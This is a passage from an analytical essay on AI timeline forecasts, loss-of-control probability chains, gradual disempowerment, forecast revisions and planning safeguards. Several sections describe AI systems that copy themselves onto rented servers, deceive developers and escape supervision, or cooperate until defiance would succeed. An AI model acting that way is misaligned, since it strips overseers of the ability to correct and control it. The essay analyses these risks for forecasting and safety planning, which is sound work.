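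Others put more weight on how slowly society changes. In eWeek, the risk expert Malcolm Murray said that institutions, infrastructure and politics slow everything down, and that the events of *AI 2027* would require AI with many more practical skills. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, argued that armies and governments took decades to develop and couldn't simply absorb a superintelligent computer. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that greater intelligence can't reveal a drug's effects over decades of use or bring an election forward.

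Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the length of this delay, or "diffusion gap", which it defines as the time from when an AI could do 90% of knowledge jobs to when AI actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

That delay applies to AI that employers have to approve, install and learn to trust. An AI that had copied itself onto rented servers wouldn't need an employer's approval, but it would need chips, electricity and repairs, all of which people currently supply. That is why the AIs in *AI 2027* hold off until they have robots and factories. If people can no longer prevent a takeover, physical limits therefore seem more likely to delay its visible stage than to stop it.

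### Whether people could reverse it

Carlsmith expected early failures to serve as warnings, since weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them. Serious accidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. People have held back from using technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and most countries avoid human cloning.

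But Carlsmith gave several reasons not to rely on warnings. People can recognize a problem without knowing how to solve it, and less careful developers may carry on anyway. More capable systems may also produce fewer warnings because they are better at predicting what people will notice. Climate change is his example of a slow response. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began paying attention in the late 1960s, and the problem is still getting worse. He estimated that if AI systems seeking power did a trillion dollars of damage, there would be a 40% chance of the problem growing until it permanently disempowered almost everyone.

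Pausing development is the most obvious way to break the chain earlier. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That would require an agreement among companies in several countries and a way to detect cheating. Comparable arms-control systems took decades to build, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed industry-wide limits based on a shared metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A shared metric could help companies agree on when to stop, but they would still have to verify that their rivals had stopped.

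### From 60% to a much smaller number

The table below multiplies Clark's 60% by the chance of each later step, given that all the steps above it have happened. Every input except the 60% is invented.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research by the end of 2028 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Progress speeds up sharply | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| People can no longer check the work | 40% | 60% | 90% |
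| The systems have aims that conflict with ours | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| They can act on those aims on a large scale | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody can reverse it | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **Loss of control by this route** | **0.2%** | **2.5%** | **22%** |

Three people could therefore agree on the 60% forecast for 2028 but differ a hundredfold on the chance of losing control. None of the inputs in the middle column is especially optimistic, yet the result is 24 times smaller than 60%. A headline that presented "60% by 2028" as a 60% chance of losing control would be wrong even in the high case.

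The results also cover loss of control at any time, because only the first step has a date. If the other five steps take at least a year in total, people could lose control by the end of 2028 only if AI has automated research by the end of 2027, which Clark thinks is 30% likely. The middle figure for losing control by the end of 2028 would then fall to about 1.3%.

The steps are not independent, and treating them as independent can make the answer far too low. If the last three steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. But suppose alignment is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy, and each step has a 90% chance in the hard case and a 10% chance in the easy one. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is (0.9³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2, or 36.5%. The table avoids this mistake only if its inputs take the earlier steps into account,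 which people find hard to do. Someone who imagines a world where AI has deceived its developers and escaped their supervision should probably give that AI a better than usual chance of acting on its aims.

Carlsmith's real estimate has the same structure. Besides the figures already given, he gave a 65% chance that the necessary kind of AI would be feasible by 2070, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build it, and a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The six figures multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He warned that long chains of steps can lower the result because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability.

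He also regarded his product as a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen without one of the steps. He didn't think it required a sudden acceleration, for example. The table is also a lower bound, because it covers only one way of losing control.

### Losing control through delegation

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control without conflict, by handing over one task after another to AI systems that do what their users ask.

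People influence economies and governments by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. If AI did most of the work, many more governments could be in that position. The possibility that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd restrains even dictators, but an automated army might remove that restraint.

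Competition would make it hard to keep humans making decisions, since a company that insisted on this would lose business to one that didn't. Some remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If the state replaced lost wages with payments, people would rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

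On this account, no single advance causes the loss of control, so there may be no single date to forecast. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single responsible agent or defining event. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

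In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. A ten-year range seems to suit a gradual process better than a single year, although the 50% is a personal judgment. Forecasters could also predict when something measurable will happen, such as AI making most major corporate decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of those decisions, among other indicators.

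The case for gradual disempowerment rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might still do enough of the work to keep their influence. A slow process also gives voters more chances to object, but they would have to notice it while their objections still counted. Rising incomes and better public services could keep them from noticing.

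### Why it may be too late before anyone notices

The point of no return can come before any visible takeover because safeguards take time to build. Suppose AI systems openly seize power in 2031, but nobody could have shut them down after the start of 2030. If the quickest effective safeguard takes 18 months to build, someone has to start on it by the middle of 2028. After that it is too late, even though the systems are still under control and may be behaving well.

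Good behavior might also be misleading. Carlsmith notes that an AI with long-term aims could have reason to cooperate for as long as open defiance was likely to fail, even long after its release. People might take those years of cooperation as proof that their safeguards worked. They could also lose influence without any deception, by gradually delegating more to AI systems. By the time the loss was obvious, shutting the systems down could mean shutting down the economy.

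But the order isn't fixed. Staff at the leading companies are already describing visible trouble, and they can still stop training new models. A frightening accident could make governments accept restrictions that seem politically impossible now, and that would delay the point of no return. Kokotajlo, who wanted forecasters to estimate the date of this point instead of the takeover, acknowledged that influence might fade over several years and that the process might already have begun.

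## What happens when a named year is revised or passes

Forecasters usually revise a date several times before it arrives, and most of the predicted dates for advanced AI that have already passed were too early. Supporters of naming a year think revisions let the public learn what forecasters know. Opponents expect people to remember only that the year was wrong and to ignore the next warning.

### Dates since 1965

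In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The same year, the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end soon afterward. In a 1997 book, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, described a world ruled by machines in 2050.

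Simon was plainly wrong. Good's forecast is harder to judge, because "more likely than not" leaves a fair chance that nothing happens. Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has four years left. Warwick's date is more than twenty years away. The failures show that confident people have been badly wrong about AI, but they are weaker evidence that today's dates are wrong, because some people will always have predicted a one-time event too early.

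In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third were for 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. AI Impacts later found an error in the data behind that comparison, which weakens the claim that experts know no more than other people. That doesn't show experts are accurate, since many of the predicted dates have yet to pass.

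A forecaster who says "in twenty years" is seldom held accountable for it, but Kokotajlo's dates are now only one to three years away, so people will soon be able to check them.

### How Kokotajlo's date has moved

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI. The table adds Kokotajlo's later changes.

| Forecast made | Median | Event | Reason for the change |
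|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | AGI | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | AGI | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Point of no return | Partly a different event |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | None recorded, but he joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | Lifland's argument about what benchmarks leave out |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | None recorded, but it followed a discussion with Greenblatt |
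| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | AGI | Faster progress in AI coding |
| August 2026 | Early 2029 at the latest | AGI | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Automation of AI research | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The two oldest dates are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the group guessed that this "maybe" corresponds to a median of 2070. By early 2020 he had raised the 30% to 40%, which gives the reconstructed median of 2050. Some of the drop to 2030 later that year, apparently the biggest change of mind in the table, came from switching to the point of no return, which could arrive years before AGI.

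Lifland's dates have moved a long way too. In 2021 his median was 2060, partly because he assumed that people who go into AI safety are biased toward early dates. He cut it to 2050 in July 2022, after AI did much better on mathematics and general-knowledge tests than he had predicted. By January 2024 it was 2038, by April 2025 it was 2031, and by January 2026 it had moved later, to 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why he made two of the changes in 2024, though he thinks one came partly from spending time around people with earlier dates. This suggests that forecasters make some revisions because of the people around them as well as the evidence.

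The later dates given in January 2026 had a clearer source. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding.

Within three months the group had reversed much of the change. On 2 April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised time-horizon measurements showed a faster trend, and Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had all followed that trend. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also made a judgment call to lower the time horizon he required for an automated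 coder. The group also gave some weight to events outside the tests. Anthropic's coding tool was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and researchers at AI companies were repeating their early predictions in private as well as in public.

In August the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter, although Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved by about another half a year, to November 2027. The simple uplift formula gave May 2028, but his overall forecast combined several methods. Lifland and colleagues gave Kokotajlo's 80% interval as January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's interval started almost as early, in June 2027, but ran to October 2070.

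Kokotajlo's medians for an automated coder in January and April both fall inside that August interval, so the spring and summer revisions would have been little surprise to someone who had seen the whole range. Following only the headline year for AGI, a reader would have seen it go from 2027 to 2030 and most of the way back. The revisions went in both directions, which is mildly reassuring. If a forecaster's dates always moved the same way, we could predict the next change, and the forecaster should have made it already. November's change is less reassuring, because it followed a result that was very unlikely according to the August forecasts.

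### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario never changed, so it is easier to score than the forecasters' medians. For each measurable prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the real rate of change with the rate in the scenario. They estimated that overall progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and at about 70 to 90% in August.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
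|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI automates much of coding | Early 2026 | Broadly correct |
| China pools its AI projects behind a national effort | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Leading US company secure against crime syndicates and insiders | Mid-2026 | Not achieved |

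The prediction for SWE-bench Verified was among the worst misses. The best score was 72% when the prediction was made, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the expected 13. The authors also expected more public concern about AI than a survey found, which they called their biggest error. They added that AI seems far more prominent than a year earlier, though people who work on AI risk are badly placed to judge that from their own conversations.

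A forecast's grade depends on how it is calculated. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained a mistake. Averaging by category put overall progress at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They used the category average, the less flattering method. In August, however, they dropped predictions that had expired, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. That was reasonable for tracking current progress, but it removed the SWE-bench miss, so part of the improvement since February may come from the change in what they counted.

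At 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive between March and October 2027. The February forecast assumed 65% of that pace and allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. Under those assumptions, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, by November 2026 AI was speeding up research by an amount that the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. The estimate is uncertain, but it probably matters more than a company's valuation because this speedup drives the whole scenario. None of the graded predictions is about people losing control, which the scenario places in late 2027.

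### How other forecasters did on 2025

The *AI 2027* team, only a handful of people, graded its own predictions. A larger test is an online survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would be like by the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results jointly with the survey's organizers and the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of the participants had professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group leaned toward early dates.

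| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
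| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but far off on the two measures of AI's place in society. They expected half the revenue that the companies actually earned and about three times as much public concern as there was. The revenue figure they started from was a few months old, but their forecast would probably have been much too low even with a correct one.

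They also underestimated one of the dangers. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during the year, and it did. Many had argued, it seems correctly, that models couldn't come up with truly new threats, but the rating could also rise if a model gave useful help to people with only basic training. A 30% event that happens isn't much of an error by itself, but an official who read "30%" as "no" would have been unprepared.

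People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later, who did better by too little to be meaningful. This weakens the hope that concrete predictions will reveal who is right, because people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about what those scores lead to. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as two people who disagree mainly on that question. Grading a few years of benchmark predictions could show which forecasters are careless without settling the argument about dates.

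### The headlines of January 2026

The AI Futures Project had tried to prevent confusion about the year in the title of *AI 2027*. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note near the top explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. They released the new model five weeks afterward, and newspapers still reported a delay.

The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for humanity's "possible destruction". Inc. magazine reported in its headline that the expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although the killing in the story happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported "about a three-year delay" and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying "around 2030", without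 making clear how the two dates were related.

The years 2027 and 2034 weren't comparable because they came from different people. The group's website let visitors enter their own assumptions, but it opened with Lifland's by default. Several newspapers mistook the resulting 2034 date for Kokotajlo's prediction and compared it with 2027, which had been the mode, or single most likely year, of the earlier forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025 (from 2028 to December 2030), and Lifland's by about three and a half (from 2031 to January 2035). "About three years" was therefore a decent description of the change, but a reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have thought it was seven.

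The website had stated whose assumptions it was showing, but the group still changed the default to Kokotajlo's and published a correction naming the articles. The correction doesn't seem to have reached everyone, as on 12 October 2026 Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, again wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. His median had never been 2034, and it had been moving earlier for six months. Four weeks after the article, the group announced that AI would probably be better than people at research in 2027.

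One small website is weak evidence of what most readers believe. Still, the episode shows how a revision can mislead people more than the original date did. A careful reader of the January coverage would have concluded that there was more time than before, and would have had to notice an April blog post to learn that the forecasters no longer thought so.

### Who pays for a false alarm

People who warn about unlikely disasters have good reason to expect blame when nothing happens. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, and the money would be wasted if the virus never came. Those who would have to warn under their own names rated their willingness to do so at 4.56 out of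 7, compared with 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous. They were also much more worried about blame.

The fear of criticism was specific to unlikely risks. In another study, participants imagined either a 1% chance of a storm killing 100 million people or a 99% chance of one killing a million, which gives nearly the same expected number of deaths. They were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely. Among 500 AI researchers, those asked about an unlikely but severe AI risk feared criticism more than those asked about a likely, milder one.

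The fear in those answers seems justified. Participants, and a separate sample of judges and lawyers, judged a warning less justifiable if the risk hadn't materialized, even though the evidence at the time was the same. But a warner who had said that the risk was unlikely and still worth addressing was seen as more trustworthy and less to blame. Someone naming a year may feel safer leaving out the probability, because a vague warning is hard to prove wrong, but stating it offers better protection if the year passes and nothing happens.

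The studies used imagined situations and found mostly modest effects, and none tested a missed date. Experiments on weather forecasts come closer to testing one, because participants see a series of warnings and learn which were right. Psychologists at the University of Washington asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice, and gave them advice that was sometimes a false alarm. PreventionWeb describes the result as the first evidence that false alarms make people less likely to follow weather warnings. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people were more inclined to trust and follow warnings that included a probability.

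Someone who hears a weather forecast of "30% chance of ice" on a hundred nights can learn that it means about thirty icy mornings. Nobody will see superintelligence arrive a hundred times, so the public can't learn from experience whether to trust a forecast of "20% by the end of 2027". Smaller predictions about benchmarks and revenue can partly make up for this, if people outside the field follow them.

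### Climate deadlines that passed

Climate campaigners have more experience with named years than AI researchers do. After the UN's climate panel published a report in 2018, many politicians and activists began saying that the world had twelve years left to avoid disaster. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argued that a fixed deadline could backfire. If the year came and the world looked much the same, people might decide that scientists had raised a false alarm, or that it was now too late to act. The paper urged the panel to take responsibility for how others were using its report and to challenge the deadline openly.

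Wagner and Samaras were more forgiving of the deadline in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, calling it "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". The climate doesn't suddenly change in a particular year, but emissions do have to fall steeply within roughly 12 years to meet the target. On this view, a simplified date can be useful if it motivates people to start acting, and the objection about credibility doesn't answer that argument.

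At least one such deadline has passed. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years, and that the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become almost unattainable if emissions were still rising or level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen now that the three years were up. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and later climbed to new records. Governments kept negotiating under the same agreement, so the missed deadline didn't end the effort. It may have made later deadlines less persuasive, but that effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened in those years.

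The comparison is limited because the 2017 date was a deadline for acting, while most AI dates are predictions of an event. People may despair when a deadline for acting passes, but they are more likely to relax when a predicted disaster fails to arrive. A forecast of the point of no return could lead to either reaction. In 2020, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this point would come by 2030. If no disaster is visible in 2031, some people could conclude that the warning was false, while others could believe that the point had passed unnoticed and that safety work was now useless.

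### What 2027 will and won't settle

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord predicts that if 2027 passes without incident, some people will dismiss the *AI 2027* authors, or everyone who worries about AI. He expects this because so many people heard of the scenario and so many journalists reported it as a sharp prediction. Most people, he writes, take a named year as the moment when "they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they will take it as a median.

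When the scenario came out, it would have been unfair to call an uneventful 2027 a failed forecast, because its authors thought that outcome more likely. Since November 2026 they have said that AI will probably surpass human researchers in 2027, and have given a 35 to 65% chance that it will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. An uneventful 2027 would now be a miss for the 2026 forecast, but not for the original scenario. People will have to keep the two separate to judge either fairly, and the January coverage makes it hard to be optimistic that they will.

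Even well-informed listeners shorten these forecasts. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil by saying that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence "next year". Near the start of the recording, Kokotajlo says that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, but might come in 2028 or 2029. He also corrects the suggestion that he thinks AI will probably have killed everyone within a couple of years. He says that people will probably have lost control by then unless the companies slow down substantially.

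Erdil and Kokotajlo also gave probabilities that can be scored later. Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, through an explosion in AI research, at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Suppose someone trusts them equally today and treats Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%. If 2028 ends without the event, Erdil will have given that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo 50%, so the odds should move to 8 to 5 in Erdil's favor, or about 62%. If the event does happen, they should move to 5 to 2 in Kokotajlo's favor, or about 71%. Either result should shift opinion noticeably, but not nearly enough to discredit the forecaster who did worse.

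A forecaster can also name a later year without changing the forecast to avoid being wrong. In the invented forecast from the beginning, the mode was 2028 and the median was 2030. Suppose 2027 and 2028 both pass without the event. The remaining years hold 70 of the original 100 percentage points, and the cumulative total reaches half of that during 2031. The median has moved by one year, even though the most likely year has passed, and the forecaster has only removed the years that are over.

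The forecasts' assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down will cause more trouble. If companies or governments do slow it down in 2027, perhaps because of these warnings, the year will pass without testing the forecasts. The forecasters could fairly point this out, but skeptics could also fairly complain that the forecasts had become impossible to refute. The forecasters could reduce this problem by saying in advance how large a slowdown would count and by how many months it should move their dates.

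Some people who share the concern think the latest revision went too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but argues that they are evidence about automating AI research and don't show whether an AI that could do that would soon match experts in all other fields, where the necessary data might take much longer to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mowshowitz also thinks much of the November rush was people catching up with evidence they should have acted on months before, which would mean that the earlier forecasts, which named later years, were the larger mistake.

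We can only guess whether a missed date would make the public stop listening to warnings about AI. The closest experiments tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that political scientists in Zurich showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People stayed more concerned about the present harms. But the headlines were new to them, and nobody told them years later that a predicted catastrophe hadn't happened.

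No published study seems to have measured trust in AI warnings before and after a well-known date passed, or compared people who had heard only the year with people who had also heard the odds. Researchers could still run such a study for 2027 by surveying people before the year ends and again in 2028. It would help to include legislators and their staff, because so few Americans name technology as the country's main problem that a loss of credibility might matter most among the few thousand people paying attention.

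## How the choice of date changes a safety plan

Safety planners have to pick a date for finishing each safeguard before forecasters agree. The most likely year, the median and the 10th percentile of the same forecast can lead to very different plans. Which one to use depends on how harmful it would be to finish too late compared with too early.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), the statistician Gneiting argues that anyone who wants a single number should first decide how to score it, or which feature of the forecast they want, such as the mean or a percentile. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the best choice for several kinds of penalty. The median is best if the penalty for a miss grows in proportion to its size, equally in both directions, and the mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the miss. The mode, or most likely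 value, is best only if every miss carries the same penalty, whatever its size. Being one year late with a safeguard is rarely as bad as being ten years late, so the most likely year is usually a poor choice of deadline.

### The readiness rule

Suppose a safeguard costs *a* for each year that it stands ready before anyone needs it, counting maintenance and the other work that people could have done. Each year that it comes too late costs *b*. Let *F* be the chance that the event happens before the safeguard is ready. If the planner puts off the finishing date by a year, there is a chance of 1 − *F* of saving *a* and a chance of *F* of losing another *b*. Delay is worthwhile while *a*(1 − *F*) is larger than *bF*, and the expected cost is lowest when the two are equal:

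*F* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If each year late is nine times as bad as each year early, *F* is 1/10, and the planner should finish by the 10th percentile. If the two are equally bad, the median is best. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (Ghosh, Sahare and Mukhoti, 2020) gives the same formula for shortages and leftover stock.

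The table applies the rule to Kokotajlo's and Toby Ord's forecasts as they stood in Ord's 2026 essay. The dates are approximate.

| Cost of a late year, compared with an early one | Percentile to use | Kokotajlo | Ord | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50th | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
| 4 times | 20th | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| 9 times | 10th | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |

Two people whose median forecasts differ by eight years could differ by only two years on when to be ready. The gap shrinks because neither can assign any probability to the past, and both assign some to the next few years.

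If the safeguard takes three years to build, work should start in 2026 on Ord's forecast and should have started in 2024 on Kokotajlo's. Since 2024 has passed, the best remaining choice on Kokotajlo's forecast is also to start immediately. The two forecasts lead to the same choice only because the safeguard is slow to build. If it took one year, work should start in 2026 on Kokotajlo's forecast and in 2028 on Ord's, and someone who trusted Ord's could reasonably spend two years on something else first.

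The two forecasts still justify spending different amounts on speed. Suppose extra money would let the team finish at the end of 2028 instead of the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that the event will have happened by about then. With *b* at nine times *a*, finishing a year sooner saves at least (9 × 0.28 − 0.72) × *a*, or 1.8 times *a*. On Ord's forecast the chance is still not far above 10%, so the two terms nearly cancel and a crash program would be hard to justify. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, which would make speed worth even more.

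Sarma and colleagues consider the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 to be of "limited operational consequence", because they care more that informed estimates of its arrival have moved much closer. The difference may matter little to a government deciding whether to take the subject seriously, but it matters to a team that needs those three years to build a safeguard.

### Where the rule breaks down

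The loss from having a safeguard ready too early or too late may not grow in proportion to the size of the miss. Ghosh and colleagues use the example of chemotherapy drugs, where a shortage on one day can interrupt the whole course of treatment. They work out the best choice when losses on both sides rise with a power of the miss. Suppose an event is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years, and being one year late is nine times as bad as being one year early. If losses are proportional to the miss, the safeguard should be ready in two years. If both losses grow with the square of the miss, it should be ready in five years, because the loss from being ready a decade or more early is now very large. If only the loss from lateness grows that way, it should be ready in about 17 months. Nobody seems to have measured how these losses grow for AI safeguards, so planners should probably try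 more than one assumption.

People may also lose control of AI permanently, in which case a safeguard that arrives a year late is as useless as one that never arrives. The loss from being late is then a fixed amount, *L*, however late the safeguard is. Waiting another year makes sense only if the chance of the event during that year, given that it hasn't happened yet, is below *a* ÷ *L*. If *L* is 100 times *a*, that threshold is 1%. In both forecasts, the chance is well over 1% in a typical year of the next decade, so the safeguard should be ready as soon as possible. If *L* stands for human extinction, the same calculation would justify preparing immediately for almost anything, which is the problem that Sarma and colleagues warn about. A planner with a limited budget then has to compare safeguards by how much risk each removes for its cost, and the exact date matters much less.

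The two forecasts in the table also describe different milestones, top-expert-dominating AI for Kokotajlo and transformative AI for Ord, which may explain some of the remaining two-year gap. More importantly, when a particular safeguard is needed may depend on a different event. A company needs to protect a model's weights by the time they are worth stealing, which could be well before the model matches every expert. The rule works only with a forecast of the event that makes the safeguard necessary.

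Finally, low percentiles are the hardest part of a forecast to check. Only about one event in ten should happen before a good forecaster's 10th percentile, so it takes dozens of settled forecasts to tell whether the forecaster's early dates are reliable. METR's estimate for Anthropic had looked very unlikely on Kokotajlo's August inputs. One surprise doesn't prove that he gave early dates too little probability, but it is a reason to treat a 10th percentile of 2027 as a rough figure. If choosing too late a year is 99 times as bad as choosing too early a year, the rule calls for the 1st percentile, which is mostly guesswork.

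### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A funder with many projects can prepare for several dates at once. It can multiply the probability of each period by its leverage, meaning how much good a given amount of work would do if AI arrived then. Sarma and colleagues point out that telling a decision-maker an event has a 20% chance reveals little about whether any particular action would change that chance. The leverage weights are meant to supply that information.

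The probabilities below are Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's forecast for successive American presidential terms. The weights are invented and give more leverage to early arrival, as Greenblatt does.

| When AI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Product | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 3 | 84 | 44% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 2 | 70 | 37% |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% | 1 | 13 | 7% |
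| Later | 24% | 1 | 24 | 13% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Even with three times the leverage, the current term gets less than half the effort, and a fifth goes to arrival after January 2033.

Dividing effort in proportion to these products is the best policy only if returns diminish in such a way that each doubling of effort on a period adds the same amount of good, multiplied by that period's leverage. If returns diminish more slowly, so that four times the effort achieves twice as much, the shares become 56, 39, 1 and 5%. If they don't diminish at all, the funder should put everything into the current term. Returns on AI safety work probably do diminish, because the best people and projects get funded first, but nobody knows how quickly.

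The weights matter at least as much. For work that aims to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, late scenarios looked best to Forethought. With weights of 1, 1, 2 and 3, the same probabilities give shares of 17, 22, 16 and 45%. Two funders could therefore both accept Kokotajlo's forecast and still support almost opposite sets of projects.

These shares apply to everyone's work combined. If other funders already devote 70% of their money to the current term, a small new funder who agrees with the 44% should give all of its own money to the later periods. Ord worries that the field may already lean too far toward early dates, but admits that it is hard to know the full range of work under way. A survey of which dates existing projects are designed for would help a funder more than another small revision to the forecast.

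### What a single date removes from the plan

A funder who plans only for 2028 has no reason to fund a doctorate, a new research field or a junior official who might run a department in 2036. Planning only for 2038 lets a funder postpone emergency measures, such as securing model weights quickly or agreeing on who may order a shutdown. Either funder would be missing something they wanted if the date turned out wrong, although restarting slow research is easier than improvising an emergency measure.

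A single date also makes irreversible decisions look safer than they are. A foundation that is sure of 2028 may spend its whole endowment by the end of that year. By Kokotajlo's probabilities for the presidential terms, there is a 72% chance that AI would arrive later, when the foundation had nothing left. Campaigners may use up their credibility, or tie themselves closely to whichever party is in power. A late date encourages other irreversible decisions. A company is more likely to publish a model's weights, which nobody can take back, if it believes that nothing dangerous will happen before 2038.

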